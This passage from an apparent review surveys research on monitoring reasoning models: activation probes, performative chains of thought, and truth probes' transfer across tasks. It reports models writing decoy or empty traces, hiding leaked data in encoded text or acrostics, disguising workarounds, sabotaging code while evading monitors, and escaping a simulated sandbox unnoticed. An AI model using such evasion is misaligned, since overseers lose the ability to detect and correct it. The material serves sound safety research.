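a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / sum of exp(q·h(s)) over all tokens s so far

score for an option = sum of a(t) × (w·h(t)) over all tokens so far

A softmax then turns the four options' scores into probabilities. Suppose a trace has three tokens so far, with q·h equal to 0, 3 and 0. The weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05. If w·h for option B is 0.1, 4 and −0.2, the option's score is about 3.6, nearly all of it from the middle token. A probe that read only the last token would give B a score of −0.2 and miss the evidence in the middle token.

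During training, Boppana and colleagues cut the traces at random points so that the probe would learn to work at any length. They trained one probe for each layer, compared the layers on the test questions, and reported the best, which slightly inflates the scores.

They also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out an answer already present in the activations rather than computing one. The check is weaker than it sounds, because a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that could help with new questions, so it would fail even if the real probe was computing the answers. Testing the real probe on a different set of questions gives better evidence. Trained only on MMLU-Redux, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond 67.8% of the time, and further training on about 20 GPQA questions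 made almost no difference. For GPT-OSS, the figure was only 50.7%.

### How far the text lags behind

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the trace, while the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. They measure this by comparing how quickly the predictions improve as the trace goes on:

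performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They smooth the accuracy curves, then average the difference between their slopes over steps of 5% of the trace. If the monitor's accuracy rises steadily from 0.3 at the start to 0.9 at the end, while the probe's rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the slopes over the whole trace are 0.6 and 0.1, so the rate is 0.5. If both rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate would be zero, because the monitor would gain as much accuracy from each new stretch of text as the probe gained from the activations.

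| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate falls almost to zero on the harder questions, which suggests that the model was still working out its answers as it wrote. GPT-OSS fits this account less well, because its rate on GPQA-Diamond is still 0.227, about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. The probe transfers poorly to GPQA-Diamond, but that can't fully explain GPT-OSS's rate, since forced answering doesn't use the probe and still gives 0.185. GPT-OSS also writes fewer steps, which makes its slopes noisier.

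The rate compares only the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy, so it doesn't measure a constant lead. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and the monitor's from 0.2 to 0.6, the rate would be zero even though the probe was well ahead throughout. The starting accuracies therefore matter as much as the rate.

The lag also depends on what the text monitor was allowed to do. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to wait until the trace favoured an option before predicting the answer. If it had been allowed to answer the question itself, it might often have predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer to an easy question before the trace began, because both models would get it right. So the experiment shows that the trace is slow to state the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer couldn't have been guessed earlier from the text.

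Boppana and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Redux with smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The best probe's average accuracy rose from 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest model, the answer became readable mostly in the second half of the trace. Early in the trace, the gap between probe and monitor was also narrower in the smaller models. A question that one model answers from memory may take another model several written steps, so whether a trace is performative depends on the model as well as the question. Some probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed at most layers, possibly because of unstable training, so the trend with size is only approximate.

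### Changes of mind in the text

Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". If models wrote these phrases just as often when their answer was never in doubt, the phrases would be a poor guide to what the model was doing. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark every step in which a model backtracked, expressed a sudden realisation or questioned its earlier reasoning.

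They then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step. DeepSeek-R1's 215 such traces, out of 522 on MMLU-Redux, had 0.020 changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. The rate in the confident traces was about half that in the others, which is a much weaker result than the abstract's claim that changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. This makes "wait" some evidence of real uncertainty, but it does not rule out that a model sometimes writes it when its answer is already fixed.

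The timing was even less clear, and a monitor can't use a written change of mind to tell exactly when the answer changed inside the model. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the probe's leading answer and checked whether a change of mind appeared in the text within ten steps. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, doubts about the reasoning appeared in the text about twice as often after such a shift as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond, there was no such pattern. For GPT-OSS, changes of mind in the text sometimes seemed to come before the shift in the probe, and the results varied considerably with the length of the window.

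### Stopping early

If the answer is readable early, a developer could stop the model there and avoid generating the remaining text. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending DeepSeek-R1's trace as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold and taking the probe's choice as the answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux with a 95% threshold, and 50% on GPQA-Diamond with an 80% threshold. In both cases the answers kept 97% of the model's original accuracy, so a model that had answered 90% of questions correctly would now answer about 87% correctly. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% with similar accuracy but no thresholds, so those figures are harder to interpret.

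The method works only if the probe's confidence means what it appears to mean. A probe is well calibrated if, among all the cases in which it reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was close to this on both sets of questions. The one for GPT-OSS was well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, where it might stop the model too soon. (Probes that predict whether an answer is correct raise a separate question, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer.)

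### Is the extra reasoning a performance?

Calling reasoning "performative" suggests that the model has already decided and is only acting out the rest. One of Boppana and colleagues' examples fits that description well. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe could read its answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

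In a contrasting example, the model changed its answer partway through its reasoning. It was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe's prediction settled on the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38 the model began considering the differences between the two versions. It then corrected itself in the text, and the probe's prediction moved to the new answer at around the same time. Boppana and colleagues present this as genuine reasoning. But until step 38, the trace had the same main sign of performance as the other one, a confidently readable answer followed by more deliberation, so only the ending distinguished them.

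An answer that the probe can read from the activations may therefore be a first guess that the model is still checking. When the guess is right, checking leaves it unchanged, so the probe's confidence looks steady in hindsight. Selecting only traces in which the probe stayed above 90% makes this worse, because it excludes traces in which checking changed the answer. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would be wrong in about one in ten readings at 90% confidence.

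Forced answering gives the performative account some independent support. If the model gives the same answer when interrupted near the start, it did not need the rest of the trace to reach it. The early-stopping results suggest that the rest still helps a little, because the model lost about 3% of its accuracy when stopped early. Some of that loss, though, may come from the probe's mistakes rather than the missing reasoning.

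Boppana and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require the model to be pretending. Training rewards reasoning models mainly for correct final answers. This tends to keep a trace relevant and reasonably accurate, but it does little to make the model brief or to make it state its answer as soon as it has one. They acknowledge that this explains long traces better than it explains made-up justifications, such as an argument for an answer that came from a hint.

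### Which steps does the answer depend on?

A more direct test is to damage one step of the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this by introducing an error into a chain of reasoning, such as a wrong sum, and removing every step after it. They measured the model's confidence by its margin, which is how far the score of the correct answer's token exceeds that of the best alternative, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores. The effect of the damage is then

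NLDD = 100 × (margin with intact reasoning − margin with damaged reasoning) / |margin with intact reasoning|

NLDD stands for normalised logit difference decay. If the margin drops from 4 to 1 when the reasoning is damaged, the NLDD is 75, and the model was relying heavily on its reasoning. If the margin instead rises from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, which means the model became more confident of the right answer.

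Some models' answers depended on the written reasoning and others' did not, even when the steps were the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had an NLDD above 96. On PrOntoQA, a test of simple logical deduction, Llama's was 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder's was 20.6. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly with an NLDD of −52.5, so its correct answers did not depend on the written reasoning.

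Ye and colleagues also compared errors at different points in the chain. Errors had the largest effect 70% to 85% of the way through, a point they call the reasoning horizon. They report that later steps contributed little or even lowered the model's confidence. On GSM8K the horizon came at step 5 of 6, so only one step there supports the claim that later reasoning doesn't matter. The method may also exaggerate the decline, because each error also removes the steps after it. Later errors remove fewer steps, so they would tend to do less harm anyway.

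All three models are small, date from 2024 or earlier, and, unlike DeepSeek-R1, were not trained to write long reasoning traces. With 100 examples per task, the study is best read as showing that dependence on reasoning can be measured step by step, not as giving a percentage at which a current model's reasoning could safely be cut short.

The study also found a clear case of a model not using information present in its activations. In Dyck-n, a bracket-matching task, the model has to track how many brackets are still open. Linear probes could read this number from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, but Gemma got none of the answers right.

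In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) trained a different kind of probe, a linear model that predicts from activations how far a reasoning model has got through its trace. They displayed the result as a progress bar. Pushing the activations in the direction that indicated greater progress shortened the reasoning and, in their tests, improved accuracy. This suggests that something related to this signal affects whether the models continue reasoning.

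How far a model has got through its text doesn't show how close it is to a decision. In the "New World Order" example, the answer was already readable when a progress bar would have stood at zero. A developer using both readings could learn that a model has an answer and is set to write much more, but not whether it would use that text to check the answer.

### Newer models do more without writing it down

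DeepSeek-R1's traces matched its internal progress best on questions that it could not answer straight away. If models become able to answer harder questions without writing anything, fewer questions will fall into that group. This ability has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a student strong in competition mathematics about 40 minutes, while the hardest that any earlier model could solve were estimated to take about 6.

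OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a large increase in what the model can do without written reasoning. The company has no current plans to let users switch the reasoning off. But even with reasoning on, GPT-6 Astra writes shorter traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty.

To find out how much this matters, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol act as a monitor and answer questions about what each model had done. In some tests, the monitor judged whether a hint had changed the answer, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. In others, it identified the steps used to solve a problem or judged whether the model had cheated on a coding task. The monitor's score combines the share of true cases it catches with the share of other cases it correctly clears, so it can't do well by flagging everything.

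When the monitor could read only the traces, it did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the difference came from short and empty traces. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared traces of similar length, and in several tests it largely closed for the longer ones. In those tests, the monitor did worse mostly because Astra wrote less, and what Astra did write was about as informative as what Sol wrote.

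In two tests, the gap remained even for longer traces. One test was about destructive actions. In the other, researchers added a patient's opinion to a medical question. This changed GPT-6 Astra's answers, but in its trace the model gave what looked like an independent reason for the new answer. Longer traces did not help because the extra text did not mention the patient's opinion. In a third test, on impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed for longer traces but remained between short traces of similar length. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's threshold for treating a trace as suspicious, and only partly to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to say openly that it was getting around a restriction, while GPT-6 Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not think this wording is necessarily a deliberate attempt to hide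 anything.

Monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs did better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the newer model's final answers more often cited the hint or opinion that had influenced them. Another reason is less reassuring. In a test that asked the models to leak confidential figures secretly, GPT-6 Astra hid them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Monitors that saw both the reasoning traces and the actions still generally did worse on the newer model.

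### When a model can choose what its trace says

A short trace gives a monitor little to read, and a trace that the model can shape at will may mislead it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring for safety. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had far more control. OpenAI's test gives a model a problem and an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures measure control over the trace, not how often a monitor fails.

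In one example, models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to use the trace to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed possible answers anyway. GPT-6 Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. It could presumably recall the name without writing any steps, so the trace did not have to relate to the question. An attention probe might have found the answer in the activations, but a text monitor would not have found it in the trace.

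The UK AI Security Institute found the same trend when it told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, as 凤凰网 reports, but still had trouble sustaining this in traces tens of thousands of words long. The institute has no figures on how often models omit such content in ordinary use, when they haven't been told to.

OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside text about something else, so if it needs written steps to do something harmful, a monitor should still be able to find them. The danger is greatest for tasks it can do without written steps, and the jump from 6-minute to 40-minute problems suggests that it can now do more of them. In tests that asked it to sabotage OpenAI's own code while avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors that read only its written reasoning much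 more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A sensitive monitor that also saw its actions caught it almost every time.

Monitoring a model's actions has limits too. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable, which is available to all users with stronger safeguards.

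OpenAI has studied what causes the decline in its own models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) find that models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. Neither ability is a perfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor. But better text prediction and reinforcement learning are also among the main ways developers make models more capable, and the researchers expect traces to become harder to monitor as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also worked on the study, has written that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the reasoning is "progressively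 diminishing" (quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*).

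## Does one internal signal of correctness work across different tasks?

When a model writes down little of its reasoning, a monitor may have to look in the activations for signs that an answer is wrong. This would be much easier if the signs were the same for every task. A developer could then train one probe on questions with known answers, such as trivia and school arithmetic, and use it on medical or legal questions whose answers nobody has checked. Researchers disagree about whether such a signal exists, partly because they have been looking for different things.

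### Four things a "truth" probe might read

A probe that seems to detect truth may be picking up whether a statement is true, whether the model treats it as true, whether the model's answer is right, or how confident the model is. Suppose a model has learned to treat 91 as prime. A user asks whether "91 is prime" is true or false, and adds that it is probably false. The model goes along with the user and answers "False" with a probability of 0.55. The statement is false, the model treats it as true, its answer is right, and its confidence is low.

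On easy questions, a capable model usually treats true statements as true and answers correctly and with confidence. A probe trained on such questions could therefore learn any of four things: whether a statement is true, whether the model treats it as true, whether the model's answer is correct, or whether the model is confident. The labels narrow this down only a little. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) distinguishes studies that label whether the input text is true from studies that label whether the model's output is correct. Neither kind of label shows what the model treats as true.

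Applying a truth probe at different points in a conversation can help show whether it tracks only the facts. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings moved with whichever answer the model kept. The facts had not changed, so the probe cannot have been tracking them alone. The paper also cites work by Kumaran in which several models stated their confidence in an answer and later chose whether to commit to it or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

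### Probes for true and false statements

Much of this research builds on a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), the classifier could train on statements about several subjects and then accurately judge statements about another. Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction in the activations was enough to tell true statements from false ones, and that it also worked on new topics and negated sentences.

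Patterns in the wording do not explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training a classifier on the words alone. After learning from statements about cities and their negations, the classifier got 50% right on negated statements about Spanish translations, the same as guessing, whereas the published probes got 96% and 99% right on two Llama 2 models.

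Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and found that the probes lost about 20% of their accuracy when "not" was added to the statements. A probe that detects truth should also work on negated statements such as "Paris is not in Australia".

Poulis and colleagues propose that the conflict arises because the answer depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false negated sentence above nearly every true one. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would do this, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris and Australia do not match.

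By the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues measured two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that tracks truth with or without it. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and after that the general direction explained more. Earlier studies that probed a single layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

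Choosing a good layer did not help when the statements took more steps to check. A statement such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" requires only two facts, but with five cities in the list, the model has to count. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. In the arithmetic tests, the number of steps seems to have mattered more than the subject. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, probes trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 transferred almost perfectly to simple facts about cities, but probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

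Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could judge the harder statements, so in some cases the model may not have worked out whether a statement was true. The harder statements were also longer. Even so, the score of 0.82 on lists of five shows that the activations contained a usable signal that the other probe missed.

Even perfect transfer between subjects doesn't prove that a probe detects deception. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies about one subject in Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on two others. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. The lies on each subject shared a format, however, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned this surface structure rather than anything about deception.

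### Errors in a model's own answers

A monitor in use has to judge what the model writes, not sentences a researcher prepared. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in the answers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and judging whether a film review is positive.

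One study found that a probe should read the tokens that contain the answer itself. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probe should read the activation at "Hartford" rather than at the end of the sentence. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets, most AUROC scores were above 0.5. However, they counted a reversed signal as a success, so that an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7, which makes these scores weaker evidence of transfer. The transferred probes also rarely did better than a simple measure of confidence, the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer. The exceptions were tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of trivia questions. Much of what transferred could therefore have been confidence,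 which a developer can measure from the output without a probe.

Confidence is least useful when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and such consistent mistakes seem harder to detect from activations than hesitation. Orgad and colleagues had models answer each trivia question 30 times, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern. The probes recognised questions that produced many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which the model kept giving one wrong answer.

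Within a task, though, the probes detected more than which answer the model preferred. Using a probe to choose among the 30 answers raised accuracy on all three tasks tested, and by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error. The gains were largest on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is right and still give a wrong one.

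They also conclude that models have separate signals of truth, each tied to a skill. Liu and colleagues were more hopeful in 2024. Their probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. On this view, a shared direction exists, and a probe needs varied training data to find it.

### One direction or many?

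Azizian and colleagues tested whether one internal signal of correctness works across seven sets of questions about general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between three sets that test factual recall, but mostly failed to transfer between these and the biology or mathematics questions. Probes trained on six of the sets did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A more complex probe, which sends each activation to one or more of 16 small networks, did no better.

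Azizian and colleagues also compared the directions of their probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. That description is generous, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found clearer separation. In five small models, the directions for school science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions had cosines of at most 0.31 with each other, and most were below 0.17.

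However, a low cosine does not always mean that two probes disagree. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two probes can have very different weights where the activations barely vary, and this makes almost no difference to their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the variation in the test data:

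similarity(a, b) = a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the activations have two unrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. Probe a has weights (1, 3) and probe b has weights (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the first number dominates both probes' scores. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A developer can't use weighted similarity to predict whether a probe will work on a new task, because calculating it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples of that task.

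Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers first asked each question without hinting at the user's opinion, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted an answer as sycophantic if the model switched to the user's suggestion.

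The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, scoring about 0.55. True statements break that instruction, so Ying and colleagues labelled them as lies. On these labels, a probe that detected only literal truth would score near 0, and one that detected only whether the model followed the instruction would score near 1. The actual score suggests that the probes detected neither cleanly.

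A probe trained on all of these datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised directions both exist, and that training on one dataset tends to find a mixture of them. This conflicts less with Azizian and colleagues' results than it first appears to, because the joint probe had seen examples of every kind of data on which it was tested. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven of their datasets, it also performed nearly as well as the specialised ones. Both teams found that one probe can cover many tasks if its training data includes them. It is harder to build a probe that works on tasks its training data leaves out.

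Results conflict on whether training a probe on several datasets helps it work on a new one. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on three datasets did much better on a fourth than probes trained on one. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC rose by 0.42 on science questions and by 0.33 on common-sense questions. Liu and colleagues' results agree with this, but Azizian and colleagues' do not. The results may differ because mathematics and specialist biology are further from general knowledge than one set of short factual questions is from another. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data available, but warn that a new type of deception could still evade the probe.

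The model may not use a direction that works across tasks. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along different truth directions and measured how much it favoured right answers over wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Most specialised directions increased this preference and the general one reduced it, but both effects were tiny. The general direction was also fitted partly on sycophantic answers, which have little to do with factual questions.

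Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make its internal representation of sycophancy less similar to that of other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Poor transfer between tasks makes it hard to set a threshold. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and used them to approve answers on a seventh, aiming to approve no more than 30% of wrong answers. With an ordinary threshold, the probes approved 34% of wrong answers on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method, which allows for differences between tasks, reduced the average to 9%, but it approved only 24% of right answers, compared with 52% with the ordinary threshold.

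### Will this line of reasoning succeed?

Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it and try again, so one trace can contain several answers for a probe to classify. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the answer in each part as right or wrong. Their probe uses the last layer's activation at the end of each part to predict whether that part's answer is right. This differs from predicting which answer the model will settle on, since the model can settle on a wrong one.

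One study tested six open reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles, KnowLogic. For a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a probe trained on GSM8K's school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.82 on similar problems and 0.80 on the harder MATH set, but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67 on them, so errors in logic were harder to detect. The same probe scored higher on GSM8K, at 0.77. A transfer score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a probe trained on the new task.

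The probes were also less well calibrated on tasks they hadn't been trained on. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.10 for the probe trained on AIME and 0.25 to 0.31 for probes trained on other data. This second group included the logic probe, even though it ranked the answers as well as the AIME probe did. A developer who reused the old confidence threshold on a new task would stop the model at the wrong times. When the probe had been trained on the same task, ending the trace once it was confident saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

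*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also found good transfer within mathematics. A probe trained on GSM8K nearly matched one trained on OlympiadBench when both were used to choose which olympiad problems the model should abandon. The paper presents this as a sign that the probe detects general properties of the activations across types of problem. But both datasets are mathematics, so the result cannot show that the probe would work on law or history.

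Some of the signal is available before the model writes anything. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would solve mathematics problems. Half of the attempts in each dataset were successful, so chance was 50%. The probes were right 60% to 76% of the time, and BERT, a text classifier that saw only the words, was right 54% to 69% of the time. A probe at this stage may be estimating how hard the question is for the model, since there is no reasoning yet to check. For Llama on olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4% before the model began writing and 75.9% at the end, so reading the finished solution did not help. On the algebra questions in AQuA, accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Afzal and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset, so these figures don't measure transfer between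 datasets.

Furuya and Tanimura's movement score needs no training, yet its results also vary across subjects, so training a probe on narrow data is not the only cause of uneven results. They also found no consistent gap between right and wrong answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics but is not a reasoning model. The signal may depend on how a model works as well as on the subject.

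### Checking steps through their circuits

An ordinary probe can flag a step as wrong without showing what went wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to the cause by building an attribution graph for every step Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for single answers. They described each graph with a fixed list of measurements, such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and how densely they were connected. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these measurements to predict whether the step was wrong.

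Within a task, this method worked better than every method they compared it with. Its AUROC was 0.92 on multi-step arithmetic (0.76 for the best alternative), 0.76 on logical expressions made of "true" and "false" (0.59), and 0.70 on GSM8K (0.63). Linear probes on the same steps scored 0.53 to 0.56, far below Zhang and colleagues' results. The type of model may partly explain this gap, since Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in a version trained to write long reasoning traces.

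Zhao and colleagues found no universal sign of error in the model's computation. The patterns were highly specific to each domain, so a failure in arithmetic looked different from a failure in logic. Some of the patterns do affect the model's reasoning, because the researchers corrected faulty steps by changing individual features that they had identified from the graphs. They consider the method impractical for routine checking because it requires too much computation. It also raises many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it had to flag 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K.

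### Results within and across tasks

The table compares probes trained on the test task with probes trained on other tasks. All figures are AUROCs, and ranges cover several models or datasets.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Trained on the test task | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Zhang and colleagues | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (KnowLogic) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
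| Zhang and colleagues | Logic puzzles (KnowLogic) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Ying and colleagues | Other kinds of truth | Sycophantic answers | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Science, common sense and fact-checking | 0.61–0.96 | 0.39–0.66 |
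| *The Confidence Manifold* | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Hallucinations (HaluEval) | 0.99 | 0.18–0.47 |

In the last row, the transferred probe did worse than guessing. It tended to rate wrong answers higher than right ones, even though the activations contained an almost perfect signal. Reversing its scores would help, but a developer would need labelled examples from the new task to know that this was necessary.

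Tasks with the same name can also differ between datasets. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested probes for hallucinations, using the activations of a separate model that reads the text. Probes trained on the RAGTruth dataset scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another dataset, HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. Those summary scores were 0.10 to 0.17 lower than the probes' scores on RAGTruth's own summaries. The training data included summaries, so a lack of them can't explain the drop.

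### Predicting errors from causes

If a model tends to get short questions right, a probe can use signs of a short question to predict correctness, but only until the questions change. A variable that the model uses to produce its answer is more likely to remain useful, because the answer still depends on it as long as the model solves the problem in the same way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

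In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a language model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. It can do this by checking whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Huang and colleagues start with a causal model containing these two checks, taken from earlier research, and search for the part of an activation that carries each check. They swap parts of activations between prompts and keep the directions for which the swap changes the answer as the causal model predicts.

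To judge a new prompt, they transplant its value for a check into prompts that the model is known to answer correctly:

h′ = (I − QᵀQ)·h(known) + QᵀQ·h(new)

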